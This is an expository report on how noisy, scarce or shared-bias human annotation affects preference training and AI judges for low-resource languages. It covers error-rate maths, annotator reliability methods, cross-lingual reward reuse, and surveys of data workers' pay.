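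However, a smaller margin takes more comparisons to detect. Chance variation falls only with the square root of the number of comparisons, so detecting a margin half the size takes four times as many. The number needed therefore grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the annotator error rate.

A developer can estimate the error rate e from how often annotators agree, if we also assume that every pair of responses has one right answer and that annotators err independently and equally often. Two annotators then agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 1 − 2e(1 − e). The 73% agreement among InstructGPT's annotators implies an error rate of about 16%. At that rate, a developer would need about 2.2 times as many comparisons as with perfect annotators.

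| Error rate | Agreement between two annotators | Margin that remains | Comparisons needed (perfect annotators = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90.5% | 90% | 1.2 |
| 10% | 82% | 80% | 1.6 |
| 16% | 73% | 68% | 2.2 |
| 30% | 58% | 40% | 6.3 |
| 40% | 52% | 20% | 25 |

These assumptions rarely hold exactly. Part of the 16% may be legitimate disagreement rather than error, since both lower agreement. The true error rate could also be higher, because agreement rises when annotators make the same mistake. People are also less reliable when two answers are close. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants judged 75 pairs of chatbot answers a second time. They preferred the same answer again in 73.9% of cases where they had first called it much better, and in 58.6% where they had called it slightly better.

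The squared growth agrees with a theoretical result in *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024), which proves an upper limit on how far a trained model can fall short of the best possible one. The limit is proportional to 1/(1 − 2e) × √(d/n), where n is the number of comparisons and d is the number of trained parameters. Keeping the limit constant as the error rate e rises therefore requires n to grow in proportion to 1/(1 − 2e)². The proof covers a simplified type of model and assumes that the developer knows e and corrects for it.

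Experiments show a similar pattern, in which errors do little harm at low rates and much more at high rates. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, treated a large reward model's preferences as correct, so they knew exactly how many labels were wrong. They reversed a chosen share of these preferences, trained a smaller model on the result with DPO, and measured its win rate, which is how often its answers outscored those of the starting model. Below an error rate of 30%, ten more points of error lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, they lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly at 45% and did harm at 50%, where the labels were pure chance.

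Gao and colleagues made labelling errors more likely on pairs of almost equally good answers, and found that these errors did about as much harm as random flips at the same overall rate. They also estimate that 20–40% of the labels in real preference datasets are wrong, but this includes cases where crowd workers disagreed with experts, and the experts may sometimes have been wrong.

These results suggest that the loss in model quality would be real but tolerable if annotators in a new language made mistakes 26% of the time instead of 16%. But the experiments used a small model, English text and a fixed number of comparisons that few low-resource languages could match.

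### Three votes on one pair, or one vote on three pairs?

Many projects ask three people to judge each pair and go with the majority. If each errs 16% of the time, the majority is wrong with probability 3e²(1 − e) + e³, or about 7%, but the developer pays for three judgments to get one comparison to train on.

By the formula above, the voted comparison is worth (1 − 2 × 0.07)², or about 0.74 of a perfect one. Three different pairs, each judged once, are worth 3 × 0.46, or about 1.4 perfect comparisons. Under these assumptions, single judgments are more useful than voting at every error rate, although their advantage shrinks as annotators make more errors.

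Some evidence for this comes from other kinds of labelling. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar proved in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) that, when workers are good enough, labelling many items once is better than labelling fewer items repeatedly, and confirmed it in experiments on images. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) compared ways of spending a fixed budget on three datasets of emotion in conversation, one of them in Chinese. Spreading labels across more items predicted a panel's votes better at all 15 budgets tested, and the difference was statistically significant at 14.

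*Quantity vs Quality* (2022) found the opposite with handwritten digits. Networks trained on majority votes learned faster than those trained on single labels and ended up at least as good. But the networks went through the same images repeatedly and could get new labels each time, which is more like having a fixed set of prompts than an endless supply.

Prompts may well be scarce in a low-resource language. If native speakers have to write them, and perhaps the answers too, preparing a new pair can take longer than judging it. At an error rate of 16%, voting becomes the better use of money once a new pair costs more than about 2.3 judgments. If a judgment takes five minutes and wages are equal, that is about 11 minutes of preparation. A speaker could easily spend longer than that writing a good question about local customs and two plausible answers.

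Repeated judgments are also worth paying for when a developer wants to check annotators against one another, learn how opinion is split, or build a test set, where a mistake can make the worse model look better. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) examined how many raters per item researchers need to compare two models reliably. On one toxic-language dataset, the best number rose from 9 to 20 once the analysis accounted for each rater's habits across items.

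### Mistakes that annotators share

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a report on a family of reward models, describes adding 12 million unchecked comparisons to a smaller starting set with almost no improvement. Adding checked comparisons did help. One possible explanation, which the experiment didn't test, is that the unchecked comparisons repeated the same errors. If all errors were random, enough extra comparisons would always help.

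Suppose that 60% of Hausa annotators have never heard of dahu and choose the fluent answer about animal welfare. Majority voting raises the error rate from 60% with one annotator to 65% with three, about 75% with 11 and about 98% with 101. Training on single judgments doesn't fix the problem, because the animal welfare answer still gets 60% of the choices and therefore the higher score. Despite this modest lead, reinforcement learning can then make the model give that answer almost every time, as with the secular answer to the grieving user.

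Common quality checks can make this worse. Keeping only the three closest judgments on each pair, as Wang and colleagues did, removes careless outliers, but it would also remove the judgment of the one annotator who had eaten dahu. The errors that Gao and colleagues simulated were not of this kind, because each occurred independently.

### The dispute over "delve"

The best-known suspected case of shared annotator bias concerns English. After ChatGPT's release, words such as "delve" and "intricate" became much more common in scientific abstracts. In April 2024, the investor Paul Graham wrote that "delve" in an email was a sign that ChatGPT had written it. Many Nigerians objected that they had learned such words at school. The *Guardian* journalist Alex Hern then suggested that ChatGPT's use of the word came from African annotators. Willison (2024) summarises the theory as follows: companies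 hire annotators in countries such as Nigeria, where workers speak excellent English and wages are low, and formal Nigerian writing has a slightly different vocabulary.

"Delve" is a good word, so calling a preference for it an error assumes that British or American readers set the standard. Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, criticises Hern and others for this assumption. But a preference that annotators share poses the same statistical problem as a shared mistake, because hiring more people who have it won't average it out.

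The theory predicts that Africans use these words unusually often, but the evidence is mostly against it. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) identified 21 words that ChatGPT overused and that had become much more common in medical abstracts. They searched for these words in collections of English from different countries, and no national variety stood out. In a much larger collection of online news, Ugwuanyi found that "delve into" was most frequent in Asian countries such as Malaysia and India, and less frequent in Nigeria and Ghana. Neither search quite settles the matter, because the first used only about a million words for most countries, and the second covered news, while Hern's claim was about business English.

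Juzek and Ward also tested whether people prefer text with these words. In their first experiment, 201 people in India chose between scientific abstracts with and without them. The result was inconclusive, and participants tended to reject abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they had heard it was a sign of AI.

In a second experiment, reported in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) compared a Llama model before and after the training stages that include DPO. Its use of "nuanced", for example, rose from 0.6 to 51 per million words. They then made 30 pairs of AI-written abstracts of similar length. One version in each pair had more of the words that the trained model favoured, leaving out "delve" and other notorious examples. Of the 400 people they recruited, 90% were in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia. After they excluded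 nearly half for failing attention checks or rushing, the remaining participants chose the version with more of these words 52.4% of the time.

Even a preference this small could matter. With a drift penalty of 0.1, a consistent 52.4% preference would multiply the odds of the favoured version by about 2.6 in a fully trained model. Random errors could not have this effect because they don't consistently favour either version.

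But the evidence for the preference is weaker than it looks. Juzek and Ward's main test treats 4,039 ratings as independent, although each person gave about 19 of them. Their other analysis, which allows for differences between people and between abstracts, gives an estimate of 52.4% with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so it doesn't rule out an even split. The very small p-value they report for this analysis comes from comparing the estimate with zero instead of 50%.

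The experiment also had no British or American participants, so it can't show whether African annotators favour these words more than other annotators do. Juzek and Ward suggest that dialect, age and haste might explain such a preference. A rushed annotator in any country might take an impressive word as a sign of quality.

Whatever the cause, models overuse particular words in other languages as well as English. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, compared a GPT-4.1 model's continuations of news sentences with the originals and found that the model overused verbs meaning "emphasize" or "highlight" in 24 of the languages. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) points out that we would expect this if models learned such habits from mostly English preference data. If they did, a taste shared by English annotators could affect how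 a chatbot writes in Tamil, but no experiment has yet traced such an effect.

### Estimating each annotator's reliability

Some annotators make many more mistakes than others, and a majority vote counts them all equally. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating each person's reliability without knowing the right answers. Suppose that Amina, Binta and Sani all judge the same 100 pairs, with these invented results:

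| Who disagreed with the other two | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 44 |
| Amina | 12 |
| Binta | 14 |
| Sani | 30 |

A simple version of the Dawid–Skene method, with one accuracy figure per person, works like this:

1. Treat the majority's choice as the right answer to every pair. This makes Amina right 88% of the time, Binta 86% and Sani 70%.
2. Use these figures to calculate how likely the majority is to be right on each pair. Where Amina disagreed with the others, either she was wrong and they were right (0.12 × 0.86 × 0.70 = 0.072) or the reverse (0.88 × 0.14 × 0.30 = 0.037). The majority is therefore right with probability 0.072 / (0.072 + 0.037), or 66%. Where Sani disagreed, it is right with probability 95%.
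3. Score everyone again, with partial credit. On each of her 12 pairs, Amina now gets 0.34 of a point instead of nothing, while Binta and Sani get 0.66 instead of a full point. The new estimates are 86%, 84% and 63%.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing. They settle at 90% for Amina, 80% for Binta and 60% for Sani.

At these final values, Amina has a 60% probability of being right when the other two both disagree with her, so the method uses her answer instead of the majority's on 12 pairs. The full version also lets a person's error rate depend on the right answer, which is useful if someone often calls harmless text harmful but rarely does the opposite.

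Estimating each annotator's error rate from agreement alone takes at least three annotators, because the agreement between two people depends on both of their error rates. If Amina and Binta agree on 74% of pairs, both could be fairly good, or one could be excellent and the other mediocre. Their rates of agreement with a third annotator, Sani, distinguish these cases, provided that all three err independently.

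The method goes wrong if Binta and Sani make the same mistake. Suppose neither has heard of dahu or several other northern dishes, but Amina has. She will often disagree with both of them, so the method will rate her as unreliable and give her answers less weight on other questions too.

### Training that allows for unreliable labels

Developers can also deal with errors during training. Chowdhury and colleagues changed the quantity that DPO minimises. If L is the usual penalty for a recorded choice and L′ is the penalty for the opposite choice, their version uses

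((1 − e)L − eL′) / (1 − 2e)

On average, this equals the penalty that the model would have received on labels without random flips. It needs an estimate of e and treats every annotator alike. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) presents another variant of DPO. When the researchers flipped 40% of the labels, ordinary DPO's accuracy in predicting preferences fell from 63.6% to 55.2%, and their variant's fell from 66.2% to 58.8%. Strengthening the drift penalty doesn't seem to work. When Gao and colleagues tried it, the models did no better or did worse. Discarding low-confidence labels did help with some kinds of error.

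Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, combine this kind of training with an idea from Dawid and Skene. They estimate the probability that each label is correct from two things: how likely the model currently thinks the choice is, p, and how reliable the annotator has been so far, η. The formula is

w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

The model then trains on the recorded choice with weight w and on the opposite choice with weight 1 − w. An annotator's new reliability is the average w of their labels, and the cycle repeats. The method can work even when only one person has judged each pair, because it uses the model's predictions in place of other people's votes.

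Cao and colleagues tested RE-PO on MultiPref, an English dataset with judgments from 227 annotators. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two people with a graduate degree in the subject and two ordinary crowd workers judged each pair. Cao and colleagues scored the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with reference answers, with a correction to keep it from rewarding length. A Llama model scored 36.7 when trained with ordinary DPO and 41.1 when trained with RE-PO. A Mistral model scored 28.8 with DPO and 31.8 with RE-PO.

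These gains are substantial, since the Llama model had scored 29.7 before either kind of training. But it isn't clear how much came from knowing who gave each label. On other datasets, which lacked that information, Cao and colleagues treated all the labels as coming from one annotator, and RE-PO still raised the Llama model's score from 40.8 to 44.1 and the Mistral model's from 28.5 to 35.5. Down-weighting labels that were implausible under the model may have been enough. With other choices of two settings, the Mistral gain fell from 7.0 points to between 1.6 and 4.9. Chowdhury and colleagues' correction scored below ordinary DPO on both models in the same comparison.

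RE-PO could do harm in a language the model handles poorly. Suppose the model gives the millet answer a probability of 20%, and an annotator with an estimated reliability of 60% correctly chooses it. The formula gives w = 0.27, so training mostly pushes the model towards the animal charity answer, and the annotator's reliability score falls. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail if the starting model is badly wrong, and they used only models already good at following English instructions.

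### When there are few annotators

Estimating annotators' reliability takes many judgments from each person, and Dawid and Skene's method also requires different people to judge the same items. Khetan and colleagues point out that with one judgment per item, the method rates everyone as perfect, because each person's answer is automatically the majority answer. They say that even with three to five judgments per item, it improves only slightly on a simple majority vote.

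If a university group collects 2,000 comparisons from 20 speakers of a small language and has a second person repeat 200 of them, any two annotators will have judged only about one item in common, because 20 people form 190 pairs. Sharing more items would make the agreement rates more reliable, but only slowly. Binta and Sani agreed on 56% of their 100 pairs, but if they had judged only 20 together, chance could easily have put the figure anywhere from 34% to 78%. A figure below 50% would make it seem that at least one of them was wrong more than half the time.

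The group could instead test everyone on 50 pairs with known answers. An annotator who errs 16% of the time would usually make between 3 and 13 mistakes, and so might look excellent or poor. The test would also require 1,000 judgments, half as many as the project.

Adding annotators without adding comparisons can reduce accuracy. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) found that when comparisons were scarce, spreading them over more judges could make the final ranking of models less accurate, because there was less information about each judge. When comparisons were plentiful, more judges helped. But keeping the team small can also limit accuracy. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) shows that, for reward models that adapt to individual users, some error remains when the number of annotators is fixed,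 no matter how many comparisons each one makes.

None of these studies tested noise-robust preference training in a low-resource language. Their main experiments used English text, images or simulated errors. Pariksha has three judgments for every pair in ten Indian languages, so researchers could use it for a first test if its records show who made each judgment. In a team of 20, a trusted speaker of the language who reads some of everyone's work and asks about the odd choices would probably learn more than any of these formulas could show, because an annotator who often disagrees with the others can explain why.

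## Can feedback in other languages or from AI fill the gap?

Feedback from other languages or from AI can partly replace local annotators. Developers can reuse comparisons from larger languages or have an AI judge make new ones, and both approaches have improved models in languages without human comparisons. But most of the tests cover languages that models already handle well. AI judges' assessments also differ most from people's on natural phrasing and invented facts, which local annotators are well placed to judge.

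### Reusing a reward model from another language

A reward model usually starts as a language model trained on text in many languages. Such a model tends to represent an English sentence and its Spanish translation with similar patterns of numbers. If training on English comparisons leads it to give low scores to summaries that miss the main point, it will often do the same for Spanish summaries. This works only if the model can handle both languages and the same qualities make an answer good in each.

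In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on human judgments in one language and used it to improve a model writing in another. They tested this on summaries in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese, and on chatbot conversations in English, Spanish and Russian. In some tests they used reinforcement learning. In others, the language model wrote several answers and they kept the one the reward model scored highest.

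For some pairs of languages, native or advanced speakers then compared the improved answers with those of the original model, judging 100 or 250 examples per pair. In the best case, they preferred the improved answers more than 70% of the time. A reward model trained in another language sometimes worked better than one trained in the same language as the chatbot. Wu and colleagues suggest that a Spanish reward model may learn to give higher scores to particular Spanish words, which a Spanish chatbot can then overuse to raise its score. They suggest an English reward model avoids this problem because the words it learns to reward are English. Their evidence is thin, because word counts explained almost as much of the variation in scores when reward models judged another language (63%) as when they judged their own (65%).

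The reward models were not very accurate. Some of the conversation models predicted people's choices less accurately than a simple rule based on which answer was longer. They could still improve a chatbot, probably because many of their errors were random and partly cancelled out over thousands of scores.

A developer could instead translate the English comparisons and train a new reward model on them. This worked almost as well as reusing a reward model. Averaged over 30 language pairs, an AI judge preferred the improved answers 57.5% of the time with translated comparisons and 58.8% with a reused reward model. Reuse is cheaper, since one reward model can serve many languages. English was usually a good source language, but similarity between languages did not predict success.

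All six languages have plenty of text. Wu and colleagues expect the method to work less well on questions that depend on culture. For example, a reward model trained on English comparisons is unlikely to learn why a Telugu woman's parents pay for the birth of her first child.

### Adding more languages

Okapi, a project from 2023, tried to create comparisons in 26 languages without annotators. According to *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (Dang, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024), the Okapi team translated English prompts, had a model answer them in each language, translated the answers back into English and asked ChatGPT to rank them. Translating the answers back can hide errors that a native speaker would notice, because a clumsy Hausa sentence may become a smooth English one. Okapi's models did worse than other multilingual models that had no preference training.

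Dang and colleagues translated 50,000 English prompts into 22 languages. For each prompt, one model wrote an answer directly in the target language, and another wrote one in English, which was then machine-translated. A reward model compared the two and rejected the translated answer 91% of the time. The comparisons therefore mostly trained the chatbot not to sound like a translation.

They used these comparisons to train Aya 23, a fairly small open model that already worked in 23 languages. GPT-4 Turbo judged the trained model's answers against the original model's on 200 prompts per language. The table shows results from reinforcement learning, with the same total number of training prompts in each run. The remaining cases were ties.

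| Languages in the 50,000 training prompts | New model wins | Original wins |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 46.4% | 38.9% |
| English, German, Portuguese, Turkish, Vietnamese | 54.4% | 35.8% |
| All 23 | 54.0% | 38.0% |

Training on English alone helped a little, and replacing four-fifths of the English data with four other languages helped much more. In the 18 languages left out of the five-language mixture, the model trained on this mixture won 54.9% of the time and lost 35.5%. Even in English, its win rate rose from 47.5% to 55.5% with a fifth as much English data. Going from five languages to 23 made no difference to conversations but raised the win rate on summaries from 65.1% to 70.7%. DPO produced smaller gains than reinforcement learning.

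These results suggest that a developer may not need comparisons in every language. But Aya 23 could already read and follow instructions in the 18 languages left out of its preference training, which few models can do in Zarma or Gondi. The test prompts also avoided local culture, and no native speakers judged the answers.

### Learning from 100 comparisons

At five minutes each, 100 comparisons take about eight hours, so even Cherokee speakers could supply them. Ordinary preference training can't do much with so few. Lin and colleagues use a technique called meta-learning, which looks for a starting model that can learn a new language's preferences quickly. It works like this:

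1. Choose several languages with plenty of comparisons, and take a small sample from each.
2. For each language, copy the current model and train the copy on that language's sample for one step.
3. Test each copy on different comparisons in the same language.
4. Adjust the original model so that copies trained from it would do better on these tests.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 many times, then train the resulting model on the 100 comparisons in the new language.

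If L is the usual penalty for wrong predictions in one language and ω stands for the model's parameters, the method minimises the average over languages of

L(ω − α∇L(ω))

where ∇L(ω) is the slope of the penalty and α is the size of the trial step in step 2. Setting α to zero turns this into ordinary training on all the languages together. The technique works both for reward models and for DPO.

In the main experiment, the models learned from Romance languages and then adapted to eight other languages, three of them also Romance. With 100 comparisons in the new language, meta-learning raised win rates by up to 33.4% over other methods. The choice of source languages seemed to matter little. When French was the new language, the model did about as well after learning from Vietnamese, Indonesian, Arabic and Hindi as after learning from Romanian, Catalan, Italian and Spanish.

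However, much of the benefit may come from using other languages rather than from meta-learning itself. With 4,000 Romanian comparisons, a very small model had a win rate of 71% when trained on Romanian alone, 84.5% when first trained on several languages together, and 87% with meta-learning. With a larger model and 40,000 comparisons, training on the languages together did slightly better than meta-learning in French, Catalan and Romanian.

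The data are a bigger weakness. Lin and colleagues used Okapi, whose preferences came from ChatGPT, and another public dataset. Reward models trained on the full preference data also scored the results. The experiments therefore show that a model can learn a dataset's preferences from 100 examples, but not that 100 examples are enough to learn what Romanians prefer.

### Keeping answers fluent

When Lemofouet and colleagues trained a model on translated Hausa comparisons, it refused fewer harmless requests but wrote worse Hausa. Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, found a way to avoid this problem in Norwegian, which has about five million speakers, by never training the model on translated answers.

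The researchers started with a model trained on a large amount of Norwegian text, then briefly trained it on 1,000 English examples to teach it to reply to users. During reinforcement learning, the model wrote eight Norwegian answers to each prompt, and an AI judge, Mistral Nemo, scored them. Mistral Nemo writes poor Norwegian, but the model learned only from answers it had written itself, so the scores could make some of those answers more likely without passing on the judge's clumsy phrasing.

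Five native speakers compared the fluency of the results. Counting ties as half a win, the model beat a version trained on translated answers in 67.5% of 100 pairs, and beat the judge's own writing in 91.8%. Samuel and colleagues then repeated the training with eight different judges. On an automatic fluency score out of 100, the judges scored between 39 and 84, but all the models trained with them scored between 92 and 94.

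The native speakers each spent 15 to 20 hours on 300 pairs, or three to four minutes per pair. That is close to the five minutes per comparison assumed here, although they judged only fluency and the answers were fairly long.

This method does not require fluent training comparisons, but it does require a fluent starting model, because it preserves fluency the model already has. A model that answers Hausa questions in Chinese has no Hausa fluency to preserve. The judge must also understand the language, and in this experiment it was given an English reference answer to each prompt. Without a reference answer, a judge could still reward fluent but wrong answers, as Gemini did with the dahu question.

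### Why judges can agree with each other and not with people

Most of these methods use an AI judge or reward model instead of people, either to choose between answers or to measure the results. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) tested how well 42 such judges match people's judgments in Indian languages, including 27 that they had adapted with extra training or examples.

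Part of Mukherjee and colleagues' data came from Pariksha, in which Karya's workers rated chatbot answers. They took 1,182 answers in eight languages, each rated by three people, and had five AI judges rate them too. The table shows the average correlations, where 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. The last column is calculated from the other three.

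| Quality | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person | Large panels of judges and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 0.58 |
| Hallucinations (invented facts) | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 0.67 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 0.83 |

On linguistic acceptability, AI judges agreed with one another as closely as people did, but they agreed with people much less. A developer who saw only the judges' scores might think they were as good as human annotators. The judges did far better on task quality, which depends on whether an answer meets requirements that a reader can check.

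AI judges can agree because they all rate Telugu accurately or because they share the same bias. For example, judges trained mainly on news sites and official documents might all prefer stiff, formal sentences that Telugu speakers find unnatural. Agreement looks the same in both cases, so only ratings from Telugu speakers can tell them apart.

As with human annotators, averaging many judges doesn't remove the errors they share. If r_JP is the correlation between a judge and a person, r_JJ between two judges and r_PP between two people, then the averages of a very large panel of judges and a very large panel of people would correlate at about

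r_JP / √(r_JJ × r_PP)

For linguistic acceptability, this is 0.207 / √(0.356 × 0.357), or 0.58. Two large panels of people would have a correlation close to 1. The formula assumes the panel's judges are similar to the five tested, so a better kind of judge could exceed this limit.

Small panels of AI judges help to some extent. Mukherjee and colleagues compared judges' ratings of linguistic acceptability with the average rating of two people. The correlation was about 0.25 for one judge, 0.38 for five judges together and 0.43 for a third person, so five judges were nearly as good as one person. But five people would reach about 0.62 by the usual formula for averages, so a developer who can find several speakers gains much more from them than from a panel of judges.

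Choosing judges from different companies may not solve the problem. Mukherjee and colleagues also used Samiksha, a set of health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam with ratings from Indian annotators. In each of the three most similar pairs of judges on that set, the two judges came from different companies.

Samiksha also had AI judges and people choose between two answers, which is closer to what preference training needs. The judges agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.445 but with people at only 0.128. Their agreement with people looks much worse than in Pariksha, but Samiksha's dataset combines labels from 15 annotators into a single set, so it doesn't show how often the annotators agreed with one another. If they often disagreed, even an excellent judge would have scored poorly.

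The size of the problem may also depend on the language. In the Pariksha ratings, the difference between how much judges agreed with one another and how much they agreed with people was 0.227 in Bengali and almost zero in Telugu. Some languages had as few as 60 answers, so chance probably explains part of this variation.

### Where judges do better

An AI judge agreed much more closely with people in a study of safety. For *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) gave ten models 500 prompts in each of 12 South Asian languages, on topics such as caste, religion and health. GPT-4o labelled each of the 60,000 replies as safe, unsafe, ambiguous or a refusal, and eighteen bilingual annotators checked 3,000 of them. Kappa was 0.64 between GPT-4o and the annotators, and 0.67 between annotators.

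The task probably explains much of this agreement. A refusal is easy to recognise in any language, and GPT-4o and the annotators followed matching guidelines with definitions and examples. Röttger and colleagues' experiment with hateful tweets showed how much detailed guidelines can raise agreement between people, and they may do the same between people and an AI judge. But this agreement doesn't show that the guidelines reflect what people in Odisha or Punjab consider harmful.

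An average kappa can also hide low agreement in one language. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri report that GPT-4o labelled replies to "Are Brahmins superior to other castes?" unsafe in English and Hindi but safe or ambiguous in Odia, Telugu and Punjabi. They attribute such differences to the models that wrote the replies, but some could arise because GPT-4o reads Odia less well than Hindi.

AI judges also do well in languages with plenty of data. In *TaP* (2025), Jin, Shen and colleagues asked three Chinese doctoral students to compare 300 pairs of answers to prompts based on university subjects. The students agreed with one another 77–80% of the time, and GPT-4 agreed with them 79–89% of the time. GPT-4 and five other AI judges agreed with each other more often, 90–96% of the time. A developer who used the agreement between judges to estimate their accuracy would therefore overestimate it in Chinese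 too, though by less than in the Indian languages.

### Have newer models closed the gap?

Newer AI judges are better, but the evidence for low-resource languages is sparse. One common test, M-RewardBench, consists of English comparisons that professionals translated into 22 languages. *CroCo* (2026) reports that recent open models, including one from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, pick the better answer more accurately than the models the benchmark's creators tested. However, *Lost in Translation* (2026) notes that none of the benchmark's languages is low-resource. Because the comparisons are translations, they are also a poor test of whether a judge knows local customs.

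Results on original Indian data are less encouraging. On Samiksha, GPT-5.5's scores correlated with people's at only 0.123. A much smaller Indian model reached 0.184 after Mukherjee and colleagues trained it on human ratings and gave it some rated examples with each answer it judged. Both correlations are low, but without a figure for agreement between people, it's hard to know how high a judge could have scored.

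A study of Bashkir, a Turkic language with roughly a million speakers in Russia, is more relevant to small languages. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language*, Arabov and Khaybullina (2026) asked native speakers and AI judges to score text from several models. The judges' scores for grammar and coherence correlated with the speakers' at 0.33 to 0.46. For language correctness, the correlation was 0.16, too low to rule out chance. Arabov and Khaybullina recommend keeping native speakers for evaluation.

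AI judges may also be too generous in languages they know poorly. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) tested AI judges and reward models on the same answers translated into 23 languages, and found that they gave higher scores in lower-resource languages. If a judge adds the same amount to every Bashkir score, preference training is unaffected, because it uses only the gap between two answers' scores. But a developer that compares average scores across languages could conclude that its model is doing well in Bashkir when it is doing badly.

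None of these studies tested the strongest models available in December 2026. Those models may well be better judges of Hindi or Bashkir, but a developer shouldn't assume so without checking.

### What local people still need to judge

Three kinds of judgment are hard to leave to an AI judge:

- **Naturalness.** Judges matched people poorly on linguistic acceptability in Indian languages and on language correctness in Bashkir. Samuel and colleagues' method can protect fluency during training, but they still needed native speakers to confirm that it had worked.
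- **Local facts.** Judges were weak at spotting invented facts in Pariksha, and the judge that Meta trained for *MENLO* matched people's preferences on local facts only 37% of the time.
- **Tone.** The AI judge in *MENLO* overrated the trained chatbot, perhaps because it rewarded an exaggerated local style. Direct evidence about tone in small languages is lacking.

A developer can more safely use an AI judge to check whether an answer follows instructions, is in the right language or refuses a request, but even these checks may fail in a language the judge handles very poorly.

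*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveyed 33 papers that used AI judges for several languages at once or for low-resource languages. Most relied on a single judge, and many trusted its verdicts more than the evidence justified.

A basic check of the AI judge is affordable. Suppose three speakers and the judge each compare the same 200 pairs of answers. At five minutes per comparison, the speakers' work takes 50 hours and costs $250 at $5 an hour. The developer can then see whether the judge agrees with each person about as often as the people agree with one another. With 200 pairs, an agreement rate of 75% has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so the check would reveal a serious problem but not a small one.

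The developer should compare the AI judge with individual people rather than with their average, which is easier to match because it smooths out individual mistakes. On task quality in Pariksha, the correlation between two people was 0.474. The judges' correlation was 0.418 with one person and 0.519 with the average of three, so using the average would make the judges look better than human annotators.

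It also helps to test naturalness, local facts and tone separately, since good results on one can hide bad results on another. Some pairs should compare a fluent but wrong answer with a plainer correct one, as in the dahu example. The same 200 pairs can test a reward model trained on English data, which should at least predict people's choices better than always picking the longer answer. Companies sometimes update their models without notice, so the developer would need to repeat the test from time to time.

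If an AI judge passes the check in a language, it can do most of the annotation, and speakers can concentrate on the rest. Even Cherokee's 20 or so potential annotators could complete the check in two and a half hours each, though they might find that no judge reads Cherokee well enough to be useful.

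## What are annotators paid, and how are they treated?

Annotators' hourly pay ranges from little more than a dollar to $90. Workers surveyed in Kenya and Egypt generally earn more per hour than the local minimum wage. Many still struggle to pay their bills, because the work is irregular, some of their hours are unpaid, or they have costs that an employer would normally cover. Most of the evidence of harm to health comes from content moderators, whose job is different from comparing chatbot answers.

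### Who took part in the surveys

Nobody seems to have surveyed people who compare chatbot answers in a small language. The available studies cover data workers in general, including content moderators, who decide whether social media posts break a site's rules, and people who outline objects in photographs.

Two of the studies focus on Kenya. WageIndicator worked with the Data Labelers Association to survey data workers as Meta was ending its contract with Sama, and Pidoux and colleagues wrote and distributed a questionnaire with the African Content Moderators Union. Raymond and colleagues posted their questionnaire as a task on two platforms in Egypt. In the United States, AWU-CWA, a union of Google workers, and TechEquity, an advocacy group, produced *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025).

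Three more studies span several countries. For *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025), the human rights organisation Equidem interviewed 113 moderators and data labellers. According to Altiorem's summary of that report, *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling*, 83 of them worked for contractors of Meta, ByteDance or OpenAI. Fairwork (2025), a research project based in Oxford and Berlin, surveyed people who use online work platforms for its latest ratings of those platforms. GIZ consulted experts instead of surveying workers, and took its pay figures from other publications.

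| Study | Participants | How researchers reached them | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| WageIndicator | 57 data workers in Kenya | Data Labelers Association | 2026 |
| Pidoux and colleagues | 81 people, 96% of them moderators, mostly in Kenya | Moderators' union | 2024–25 |
| Raymond and colleagues | 639 platform workers in Egypt | Tasks on Microworkers and Clickworker | May–September 2024 |
| AWU-CWA and TechEquity | 160 US data workers | Social media and worker networks | April–July 2025 |
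| Equidem | 113 workers in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines | Interviews | August–October 2024 |
| Fairwork | 776 workers in 100 countries | Mostly through the platforms | February 2024–January 2025 |
| GIZ | 38 experts, plus three regional meetings | Researchers' own contacts and reading | Published 2026 |

Unions and campaigners recruited many of these participants, so people with grievances are probably overrepresented. Of Pidoux and colleagues' respondents, 83% were out of work when they answered. WageIndicator's respondents answered during mass layoffs, and its researchers acknowledge that this may have made the respondents more worried about the future.

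Other sampling gaps probably make conditions look better than they are. Workers who had signed secrecy agreements or feared losing their jobs may have chosen not to take part. Fairwork excluded anyone with less than a month on a platform, so it missed people who quit quickly. Raymond and colleagues could only reach people who were still looking for tasks.

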